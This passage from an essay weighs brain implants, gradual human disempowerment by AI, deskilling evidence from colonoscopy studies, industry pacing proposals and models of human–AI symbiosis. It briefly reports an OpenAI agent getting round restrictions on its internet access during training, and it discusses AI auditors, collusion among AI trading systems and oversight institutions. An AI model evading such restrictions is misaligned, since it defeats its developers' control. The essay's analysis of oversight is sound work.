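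The limit on how fast people take in information seems to lie in the brain rather than the fingers. One record holder looked at a Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or nearly 12 bits a second, before making any moves. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards took in about 18 bits a second. The senses collect about a billion bits a second, but the brain discards nearly all of them.

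On Zheng and Meister's measure, the implants compare with a typist as follows:

| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate typing, best participant | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink finger typing, best reported | 40 | 3.3 |
| Speech implant in long home use | 56 | 4.7 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's target for speech | 140 | 11.7 |

Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that the target comes from Neuralink's VOICE trial. The target is roughly the speed of conversation, so reaching it would restore an ordinary ability to people who have lost it.

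Neuralink's best results are for moving a cursor. Researchers often measure this by having a person select one square after another in a grid of N squares. The bit rate is log₂(N − 1) × (correct − wrong)/time. With 900 squares, each correct choice is worth about 9.8 bits, so 62 correct choices and 2 wrong ones in a minute give about 9.8 bits a second. Neuralink says able-bodied people using a mouse reach 8 to 10 bits a second, and that one participant with an implant exceeded 10 in his first week.

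That is a remarkable achievement for someone who can't move his hands. In 2017, the best of three participants in a Stanford study reached 3.7 bits per second. But the implant bypasses the arm and is still only about as fast as one, which is roughly what Zheng and Meister would expect. Musk predicted in 2024 that implants would beat earlier records "by orders of magnitude", but the improvement on 3.7 so far is a little under threefold.

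The estimate of 10 bits a second has weaknesses. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they don't rule out a faster stream of plans inside the brain. Some tasks also give higher figures, such as 28 to 45 bits a second for reading. But the exact number hardly matters when comparing people with machines. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle, whose company Paradromics makes implants, puts human rates below 50 bits a second. A typical American home internet connection downloads about 262 million bits a second, according to Zimmer (2024) in the *New York Times*.

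Paradromics advertises more than 200 bits a second for its implant. This is the rate at which the device can transfer information, not the rate at which a person can express it. Jiang separates three quantities that people often confuse: what the hardware can record, what software can decode from the recording, and what a person can choose and confirm. Adding electrodes directly increases what the hardware can record and helps with decoding, but it may hardly change how much a person can choose and confirm.

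### A faster cable to the same brain

Suppose an office worker spends 15 minutes deciding what to say in a 300-word email and 5 minutes typing it. An implant that wrote the words instantly would cut the total from 20 minutes to 15. In general, if a fraction f of a job is transfer and a device makes the transfer k times faster, the whole job becomes

1/((1 − f) + f/k)

times faster. With f at 0.25, even an infinitely fast link makes the worker only 1.33 times as fast. Someone who can write just 5 words a minute with a stick held in the mouth would need an hour to write the same email, plus 15 minutes to think. An implant that managed 22 words a minute would cut those 75 minutes to about 29. Implants can therefore transform a paralysed person's life and still do little for a healthy one.

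When a problem is difficult, people spend much longer thinking than communicating their answer. A chess player may consider a move for ten minutes and then take a second to play it. With about 30 legal moves available, her choice carries about 5 bits of information, and sending those bits faster would not help her find a better move. People also think largely in sequence. Zheng and Meister note that even grandmasters examine possible moves one at a time, and that a guest at a noisy party can follow only one conversation.

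They use the term "Musk illusion" for the feeling that the mind is full of thoughts that can't get out fast enough. A person could think any of a thousand things in the next second, so it feels as though all of them are already present. Jiang adds that an implant would have to let people choose which thoughts to make public, a choice that Dingemanse values in language. The person would therefore have to select or approve the decoded words, which takes time.

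Sending information into the brain faces the same difficulty. The 30,000 agents at Anthropic would produce more than a million bits a second, assuming 1 bit a letter and the writing rates used earlier. A person who could take in 100 bits a second, ten times the usual estimate, would still follow less than a ten-thousandth of that output. No one knows how to load a skill into a brain, either. Jiang explains that a pianist's ability depends on her own hands, muscles and hearing as well as her brain, so a copy of her brain activity wouldn't fit anyone else. Brain stimulation might speed up practice, and Jiang leaves open whether a device could ever write simple facts into a brain.

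Ten bits a second is a lot for giving orders, though. Over an eight-hour day it amounts to about 58,000 words, and few ministers or chief executives issue nearly that many. A capable AI system can also do a great deal with a short instruction. If people lose control of such systems, it will more likely be because they don't understand enough to give the right instruction, and a faster way to give it wouldn't help.

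### Could an implant add thinking?

Kurzweil has a reply to these objections, because his plan would do more than speed up the connection between brain and computer. If artificial neurons did some of the thinking, the brain could receive just the result without having to take in every step. People already get results this way from unconscious parts of the brain. For example, a name often comes to mind without any awareness of the search for it. A computer could in principle do that search.

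Such an arrangement might need as much connection as there is between the two halves of the brain, which normally work as one mind. About 200 million nerve fibres join them. Zheng and Meister estimate that a typical neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, so the fibres could together carry up to about 2 billion. Neuralink's implant has around 1,000 electrodes, or one for every 200,000 of those fibres. This suggests that today's implants are nowhere near a second cortex, though it doesn't prove that a shared mind needs billions of bits a second.

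Some evidence suggests that a device can help with thinking itself. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded the patterns of activity in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, when people with epilepsy stored a memory successfully. Playing similar patterns back through electrodes improved their recall by about 35 per cent. The study was small, and the device reinforced the brain's own activity rather than supplying new knowledge. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a patent that Neuralink received on 17 November 2026 for an interface made from living neurons. Surgeons would lay lab-grown neurons on the surface of the brain and let them grow into it. A camera or electrodes would read their activity, and light would send signals back. This design could eventually provide many more connections, but a patent doesn't show that it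 works.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom expected little from brain implants. He objected first that brain surgery can cause infection and bleeding, risks that a paralysed person may reasonably accept but a healthy person probably won't. He also argued that a computer outside the body can provide most of the same benefits. The eye already sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, and a large area of cortex interprets them, so a good screen is hard to improve on.

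Bostrom's objection to direct exchange of thoughts is that brains have no common format. Each person stores the idea of a dog in a different pattern of connections, so a device would have to translate it into something both sides understood, which language already does. He allows that a brain might learn to use a new connection over time, as it learns to use the senses. But thinking faster would require faster versions of all the parts that make sense of the information, which means most of the brain. A prosthesis that did all that would be an artificial general intelligence, and there would be little reason to attach it to a person.

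Bostrom wrote before the recent results in speech and typing, but those results don't affect his argument about the slow parts of the brain. Ultrasound might one day weaken the medical objection.

### Most of the thinking would happen in the machine

Even if Kurzweil is right and the connection works perfectly, the cloud part of a person's mind could grow while the brain stayed the same size. If the two parts began with equal capacity and the cloud part doubled n times, the brain's share of the total would be 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). That is about 0.8 per cent after seven doublings and 0.1 per cent after ten. The combined mind might keep up with any AI system, but mainly because nearly all of it would be an AI system.

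A person who did only a small share of the thinking could still be in control. Musk has compared AI to a third layer of the mind, on top of the older parts of the brain that produce drives such as hunger and the cortex that reasons. The cortex does most of the planning, often to satisfy those drives. A person might likewise supply the wants while the machine worked out how to satisfy them. But the drives and the cortex evolved in one body, which lives or dies as a whole. A company would run the AI layer in the cloud and could change it overnight, and the person might not be able to tell their own ideas from those the company had put there.

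Competition makes this worse. A composite that consulted the brain on every important step would be slower than an AI system with no brain attached, just as the clinic lost accuracy once its radiologist took cases the AI read better. Consulting the brain less often would let the composite keep pace but give the person less control. People could choose the slower arrangement, but they would then need something other than the implant to stop faster rivals from driving it out.

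People with brain implants might also find it hard to leave the company that runs them. Zheng and Meister mention patients who were left with abandoned hardware in their eyes when the makers of their retinal implants went out of business. Those patients lost a source of limited vision. Someone whose memory and judgement had moved mostly into a company's computers would lose much more if they were cut off, so they could hardly threaten to leave.

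Uploading, the most extreme version of the idea, would mean scanning a whole brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer, with no biological part to slow it down. The copy could run faster on faster hardware, though it might still examine chess moves one at a time unless someone redesigned it. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded, and Kurzweil once expected the technology by 2040. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't record everything that determines how neurons behave. Even if uploading worked and the copy counted as the same person, everyone who stayed biological would be as slow as before.

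## Could people lose their say without merging?

Most people may never have an implant, but they could still lose control of their societies. In what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, companies, governments and audiences replace people with AI one job at a time because AI does each job better or more cheaply. Human influence shrinks with each replacement, so people could lose control without anyone or anything else taking it.

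### Why institutions have served people

People visibly influence their institutions through votes, strikes and purchases, but Kulveit and colleagues think the institutions' need for people may matter even more. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national output for more than a century, and household spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. An economy like that has to produce mostly what people want and can afford, whether or not anyone in charge cares about them.

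States have depended on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that needed skilled workers and willing recruits had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police, who may refuse an order to fire on their neighbours. Culture has depended on people too, because an idea could spread only through human minds, and one that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. (That limit has still allowed a great deal of harm, including genocide.)

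AI weakens all these kinds of dependence, and competition speeds this up. A company that has a person approve every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't. The effects can begin before the AI is ready. A student who expects software to read X-rays ten years from now has little reason to spend those years training as a radiologist, so hospitals end up with fewer radiologists to fall back on. People may not see this coming from their wages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

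Losses in one area then cause losses in others. A company that earns more from AI can spend more on lobbying and advertising. This can win it looser rules and more willing customers, which let it automate further. Using one institution to repair another may only move the problem. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but they depend on the state for their living while the state depends much less on them.

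People could lose their say even if every AI system obeyed its user. Suppose a firm's AI cuts costs as the owners ask, a minister's AI drafts the laws the minister wants, and a reader's AI finds stories she enjoys. Each system does what its user wants, but together they may leave a town with few jobs and with laws its residents can't read without help, a result nobody asked for.

### A state that lives on AI profits

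An invented country with ten million adults shows where citizens would lose leverage. Its tax revenue changes as AI takes over most paid work:

| Source of revenue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | £60 billion | £20 billion |
| Taxes on spending | £20 billion | £30 billion |
| Taxes on company profits | £20 billion | £150 billion |
| Total | £100 billion | £200 billion |

The state is twice as rich afterwards. It can pay every adult £8,000 a year, at a cost of £80 billion, and still have more left for everything else than it had before.

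Before the change, a general strike that stopped all wages for a month would have cost the state £5 billion in lost wage taxes, or 5 per cent of its annual revenue. After it, the same strike would cost about £1.7 billion, or 0.8 per cent. If five AI companies pay the £150 billion in equal parts, each can threaten to leave and take 15 per cent of the state's revenue with it.

The finance ministry also loses its own reason to pay for schools. If £1 billion spent on teaching used to raise future wages by £5 billion, a 30 per cent tax on the increase brought back £1.5 billion. If the same teaching now raises wages by only £1 billion, the tax brings back £0.3 billion. The government may still fund schools because voters want them, but it no longer recovers the money. A government could also attach conditions to the annual payments, and a protester with no wage would then be risking her whole income.

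Citizens might keep the vote but lose most of their means of enforcing the result. A government that loses an election leaves office partly because officials, police and soldiers would refuse to help it stay. If AI systems did most of these people's work, whether the government left would depend heavily on whose orders the systems followed.

Oil-rich states are the nearest real example. Political scientists call a state that lives on income such as oil revenue, instead of taxing its people, a rentier state. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such a state can pay less attention to citizens while it buys the loyalty of the elite and the army. The evidence on this is mixed. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which followed countries over long periods, found that oil income did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained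 one, so it may matter a great deal whether a country has strong institutions before the money arrives. However, every oil state still needs human police and officials, so none shows what happens when a state can do without them too.

### Votes, shares and AI delegates

People whose work was no longer needed might still have influence through their votes and property. Most pensioners, for example, do no paid work, and many receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians take great care not to offend them. A group can therefore have power without being economically useful, as long as elections work. But pensioners live in states that are still run by other people, who expect to grow old themselves, so their example is weak evidence of what would happen in a state where hardly anyone's work matters.

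Ownership also protects people. Someone with shares in an AI company receives part of its profits even if her own labour is worth nothing. The protection is uneven, because many people own almost nothing. Owners also don't necessarily direct their companies. A worker whose pension fund holds shares in 500 companies directs none of them. If companies with AI managers consistently earned more than companies with human ones, shareholders would have a financial reason to leave the decisions to AI, and could become rich but have no say in how their companies are run.

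Kulveit and colleagues cite researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs because new wealth grew much faster than old wealth. The example shows that a secure legal title doesn't guarantee a lasting share of influence, though it is a fairly mild precedent, since many of the landowners stayed rich and the people who overtook them were human.

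A more hopeful objection is that AI could make citizens stronger. A tenant facing eviction could use AI to check the landlord's claim against the law that evening, and a local newspaper with two reporters could search a whole government budget for waste. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep up with opposing AI systems.

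But the landlord will have an AI as well. Once both sides argue equally well, the result again depends on what each side can offer or threaten, and an AI delegate can't make others need its client's labour. Delegates would probably help most while people still have something to bargain with, for example by organising millions of scattered workers or voters who could never have coordinated on their own.

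### Why wouldn't people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. The scenarios include losses that reinforce one another, but little that counteracts them. He thinks this treats people as onlookers and doesn't explain why whole societies would decline without seriously resisting.

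Workers have often resisted new technology. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won rules on its use. Jedlička notes that AI now threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. He also draws on the psychological theory of reactance, according to which people try to regain a freedom when they feel someone is taking it away. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the industry, and radicals who have lost their work or their autonomy to it.

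People may also react before the technology arrives. A prediction about AI could alarm them so much that they prevent what it foretold. Jedlička calls a reaction strong enough to redirect AI development a "social singularity". He expects the results to vary by place, since the European Union, the United States and China have very different laws and institutions. Disempowerment could be worldwide and permanent only if none of these places prevented it.

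His critique shows that the assumption of a smooth, unopposed decline needs defending. Kulveit and colleagues give some reasons to expect weak resistance. Each step benefits somebody, countries that hold back may fall behind those that don't, and AI surveillance could let a state break up protests before they grow. Both sides could be right, because these reasons are mostly about whether resistance would work, while Jedlička's are mostly about whether people would attempt it.

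Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and mechanisation continued. The screenwriters did better, largely because the studios still needed scripts. Resistance is therefore likely to be most effective early, but the losses are small then and fewer people see a reason to join.

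### What doctors and students lose

People who wanted to take a job back from AI would also need the skill to do it. The best-known evidence that they might lose that skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

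The researchers compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the roughly three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The doctors may have become less attentive when no machine was helping them, but the study can't show that the AI was the cause, because other things changed between the two periods it compared. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

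Doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, which, as Margondai and colleagues explain, is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. The patients or the workload may have changed, or the AI may have helped very little. The five women among the doctors did about a quarter of the examinations but accounted for about two-thirds of the drop in detections. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

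Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones:

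| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first stage and the last. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest loss, and the less experienced doctors had about 17 months' more practice by the end, which could have hidden a loss. Timing may explain part of the difference between the countries, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect might fade once doctors stop using AI, in which case it would be more a lapse of attention than a lost skill.

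Other studies of colonoscopy are also fairly reassuring. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, discusses research by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall over three years. In a comparison of six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that those who had trained with AI performed better afterwards. A wider review of clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to AI.

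Researchers have better evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students a chatbot for mathematics practice. The students did better while they had it, but when they took a test without it, they did worse than students who had never used it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the harm. *Brainrot* (2026) summarises a study by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 programmers worked with unfamiliar code. Those with AI understood the code less well and were worse at finding errors, and they were not significantly faster.

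*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people asked for more help with logic puzzles when the penalty for asking was smaller, and that those who asked did worse after the help ended. Some may have asked because they were already weaker at the puzzles. All these experiments were short, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* warns that such results don't establish a lasting loss. The harm also depends on how the assistant works. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people handed less of their thinking to the AI when they got feedback that made them think about how they used it.

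### Dependence without loss of control

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI does not in itself disempower people, who may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. By the same reasoning, a hospital whose doctors have become less skilled depends on its AI but still controls it as long as the hospital can switch it off, change supplier or retrain its staff. The paper treats disempowerment as permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain their influence.

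People can also lose control while keeping all their skills. Excellent accountants, like the working horses, would have little leverage if no company needed their work. The colonoscopy studies therefore test only a small part of the case for gradual disempowerment.

Dependence on machines threatens people's control when they can no longer go back to working without them. If no doctor in a region could find adenomas unaided, hospitals there would have to accept whatever terms the AI supplier set. Students not training as radiologists may therefore be a bigger threat than doctors getting out of practice, because those doctors might recover their skills within months, while training replacements would take many years.

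### Slowing down so that people can keep up

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the wider problem as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for the abilities of AI systems that could have serious consequences, and C_control for people's capacity to understand, monitor and stop those systems. Neither quantity has agreed units, and a growing gap is not necessarily dangerous if people begin with a wide safety margin. But the formula shows that people can limit the gap by improving their means of control faster or by developing AI more slowly.

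In 2026, employees of AI companies called for slower development in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, so that people and institutions could keep up. The companies have a reason to listen because they still need these employees. If the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads keeps rising, the company will worry less about employees threatening to resign.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for others. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too, while Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

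These steps would address gradual disempowerment only indirectly. An evaluator can discover that a model deceives its users or helps with cyberattacks, but a model that passed every test could still replace a country's taxpayers. A slower pace would give governments time to change how they tax, educate and represent people, though they might not use it well. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get round a limit the more money it costs them. They also write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

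Opponents doubt that a general slowdown is necessary or wise. Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that the industry didn't need one, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. President Trump rejected guardrails on AI and, according to the Associated Press, vowed never to "stifle" it. A slowdown would delay useful medicines along with dangerous models. An agreement among a few large companies about how fast to develop AI could also protect them from smaller competitors.

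Competition is the main practical obstacle. In February Anthropic weakened a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. But after an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training on 20 September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and, according to Reuters, shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jedlička says gradual scenarios leave out this kind of pushback, though here it came from the developer and the public had no part in the decision.

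On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". The next day, the New York City Council questioned current and former AI company employees about the risks. OpenAI continued to announce major results, including the 722 mathematical manuscripts and the Yang–Mills proof. New York State's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will legally bind developers, but it regulates how they manage safety and lets them decide how fast to develop AI.

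## What would a lasting partnership require?

Safety laws and slower development could give people time, but they don't establish a lasting arrangement between people and machines. Hopes for one go back to 1960, when J. C. R. Licklider borrowed the word "symbiosis" from biology.

### The fig tree and its wasp

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) begins with a fig tree and the one species of wasp that pollinates it. The tree can't reproduce without the wasp, whose larvae live inside the fig and have no other food. Licklider hoped that human brains and computers would become as tightly coupled, and that together they would think "as no human brain has ever thought".

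His evidence was a record of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85 per cent of what he counted as thinking time getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two defined the noise level in the same way, so he spent several hours converting the figures and then saw the answer in seconds. He admitted, with some embarrassment, that he had often chosen which problems to attempt based on how convenient the clerical work would be.

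One man's diary is weak evidence, and Licklider hoped he wasn't typical. But if the figure is roughly right, a computer that did all his preparation instantly would have made him nearly seven times as fast (1/0.15), without surgery. A perfect implant would make the office worker with her email only a third faster.

In Licklider's division of labour, people would set the goals, ask the questions, form hypotheses, judge the results and handle rare events that nobody had planned for. They would also remember roughly when relevant work had been published, and in which journal. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and plot graphs. Tong calls this partnership co-equal, but Licklider gave the machine "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and recognising what was relevant. Search engines took over the task of remembering publications long ago,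 and AI systems now form hypotheses too.

Licklider half expected the partnership to end. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not be able to do much thinking of military importance on their own until 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though Licklider added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He expected those years to be the most creative in human history, but gave no reason to think they would last forever.

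Licklider also knew of a worse arrangement in some automated systems of the 1950s, where the remaining operators mainly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate and were there "more to help than to be helped". He refused to call these systems symbiotic, and by the four tests their operators were subordinate parts.

### Engelbart's different aim

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer whose laboratory later invented the computer mouse, wanted to improve people's own abilities. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) defined this as making a person better able to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their purposes, and solve it. Tong explains that Engelbart treated the person as one part of a system that also included language, tools, working methods and training. These all had to develop together, since a better computer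 does little for someone who still uses methods designed for paper.

Engelbart's definition includes understanding as part of the result. An AI system that designs a flood defence for a town planner may solve her problem without helping her understand why the town floods. She would then be no better prepared to notice when the next design is wrong.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman continues this tradition. According to Tong, he wants designers to build "supertools" rather than artificial teammates, and denies that more automation must mean less human control. A digital camera, for example, focuses and steadies the picture automatically while the photographer decides what to photograph. She keeps control partly because she can see at a glance whether the picture is what she wanted. A finance minister can't check an AI-written tax plan as easily, so high automation and high control are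 harder to combine in that case. Engelbart's approach also takes time, because people learn slowly, and a competitor may prefer to take the solution without understanding it.

### A society of people and agents

Licklider and Engelbart wrote mostly about one person working with a computer. In their 2026 *Science* essay, Evans and colleagues imagine eight billion people dealing with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. One trillion would be 125 for each person. They reject the idea of a single superhuman mind that outgrows everyone else. In their account, primates became more intelligent as their social groups grew, and language let knowledge build up over generations. The next leap in intelligence would likewise come from a new kind of society.

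The partnership's membership would change constantly. One person might direct a dozen agents in the morning and sit on a committee of people and AI systems in the afternoon. Copies of an agent could argue over a hard problem, and any copy could start another group to work on a smaller problem. Each group would dissolve when it finished.

Developers now shape a model's behaviour partly by having people rate its answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They would instead rely on institutions, where each agent's role limits what it may do and other agents check it. A financial regulator, for instance, would need capable AI systems of its own, because it couldn't expect staff with spreadsheets to catch AI trading systems that collude.

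This is the best reply to the claim that the more capable part must eventually direct the whole. People wouldn't have to be the most intelligent members of such a society to keep a share of control. A court clerk can enforce a deadline against a brilliant lawyer because the rest of the legal system will back the clerk.

### Experiments on arguing models

The essay's main experimental evidence comes from a study of reasoning within individual AI models, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). Two of the essay's three authors worked on the study. The team gave 8,262 problems in subjects such as logic, mathematics and science to two models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models for comparison. Another AI model then read the reasoning and counted features of conversation, such as questions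 followed by answers, changes of viewpoint and disagreements.

Solutions containing both questions and answers to them were about 35 percentage points more common from DeepSeek-R1 than from its ordinary counterpart, after adjusting for length. For QwQ-32B, the gap was 46 points. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included an objection that a compound was not benzene, while the ordinary model went straight to a wrong answer.

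Counting alone can't show that the conversation improved the answers, so Kim and colleagues intervened in a smaller model. They found an internal signal that was active when speakers expressed surprise, as in "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 number puzzles. A typical puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, while pushing the signal the other way lowered it to 23.8 per cent.

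They also trained small models on the puzzles and rewarded them only for correct answers in the right format, yet the models began to question themselves and consider competing approaches. Some models were first trained on example dialogues, and others on monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps of training on the puzzles, the dialogue group solved about 38 per cent of them and the monologue group 28 per cent. In a second family of models, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 per cent.

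Evans and colleagues conclude that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the reasoning models' advantage, but these results don't support a claim that strong. They had selected the surprise signal from many candidates, and randomly chosen conversational signals beat other randomly chosen signals by only about 4 points. Strengthening the surprise signal also made the model check its answers much more often, as a careful person working alone would. In one model family, a model with no dialogue training eventually caught up with the one that had it.

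Even if the essay's reading is right, one machine produces every voice in this "society". The experiments suggest that disagreement helps a model think, and that the model can produce that disagreement without a human partner.

### Do people have to be members?

*Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about groups of models. If reasoning together doesn't depend on biology, AI systems may be able to simulate it among themselves. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they could manage in isolation. When copies of one model debate, they often keep the correct verdict, but their justifications drift from the evidence towards whatever the group finds agreeable. Because copies can't give one another evidence that none of them has, an AI society would need outside information, though a thermometer or a differently trained model might supply it as well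 as a person could.

People have a somewhat better claim as auditors. Suppose an AI auditor misses 10 per cent of a company's offences. Two more copies with the same blind spots will miss the same 10 per cent. A human inspector who misses 40 per cent, for unrelated reasons, would reduce the share that goes undetected to 4 per cent, so she would be worth employing even though she is much worse at the job. But a second AI auditor with its own, unrelated 10 per cent of misses would reduce the share to 1 per cent. Evans and colleagues want AI systems to become more varied, which would weaken this argument for including people.

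"Humans remain in the loop" is therefore an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the claim that intelligence is plural. A state could run all the AI audits the essay proposes without any human officials and still satisfy the rule that power must check power.

Evans and colleagues cite a *Federalist* paper for this rule. The paper, usually attributed to James Madison, calls such checks "auxiliary precautions" and names "a dependence on the people" as the primary control on government. AI auditors could reproduce the precautions, but they would do nothing to restore a government's dependence on its people, which gradual disempowerment would weaken.

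Institutions can deliberately reserve roles for people. The jury is a counterexample to the essay's claim that a courtroom works whoever fills its roles. In the United States, only citizens can be jurors, even though a panel of experienced judges might reach more accurate verdicts, because membership of the community is part of the role. A legislature could apply the same principle to other roles, so that only people could vote, license a powerful AI system or order a public body to stop using one.

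For example, such a hybrid institution might hear a complaint about hiring. The labour department's AI examines two million job applications and finds that a company's system marks down anyone with a career gap. The company's AI replies that people with gaps tend to leave sooner. Twelve citizens hear both sides, question the systems and decide whether the practice is unfair. The machines do nearly all the analysis, but the law reserves the judgement for people, so an AI juror couldn't replace them just by being more accurate. The hearing might last a week, and a government impatient with the delay could abolish the institution unless people had the power to defend their place in it.

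### From partners to one organism

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas have since explored a closer union. With Alice Guan of Google, they organised a September 2026 working group at the Santa Fe Institute on symbiogenesis, in which separate organisms combine into a new form of life. Evans says in the institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* that the idea allows for an AI that "in some sense becomes part of us".

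The group plans a position paper, and some members are seeking money for research on new human–AI centaurs. Google, which has a commercial interest in how people think about and regulate AI, partly funded the meeting. The idea may still be right, but the meeting was not an independent test of the essay, since the people who wrote it also organised the meeting.

Symbiogenesis is also a mixed precedent. The mitochondrion lost its independence, and exploitation arises even in very simple artificial versions. In *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) repeated simulations that Nils Aall Barricelli began in 1953. His "organisms" were patterns of numbers that copied themselves along a row of 512 cells and sometimes helped each other multiply. Parasites also appeared that could copy themselves only with the help of a host,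 and the host did not always survive.

### What keeps a mutualism mutual?

Biologists face a related puzzle about why partnerships last, since a partner that takes the benefits without doing the work should often do better. LibreTexts' *Maintenance of Mutualisms* explains that cheating can persist in simple evolutionary models, although natural mechanisms can limit it. Cheating also occurs in Licklider's own example of figs and wasps, where one African wasp breeds in the figs of the sycomore tree but no longer pollinates them.

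Partner choice is one safeguard. On coral reefs, cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish but prefer to eat the larger fish's protective mucus. The biologist Redouan Bshary found that fish that can reach several cleaning stations go elsewhere after poor service, and that cleaners attend to these fish before those that can reach only one.

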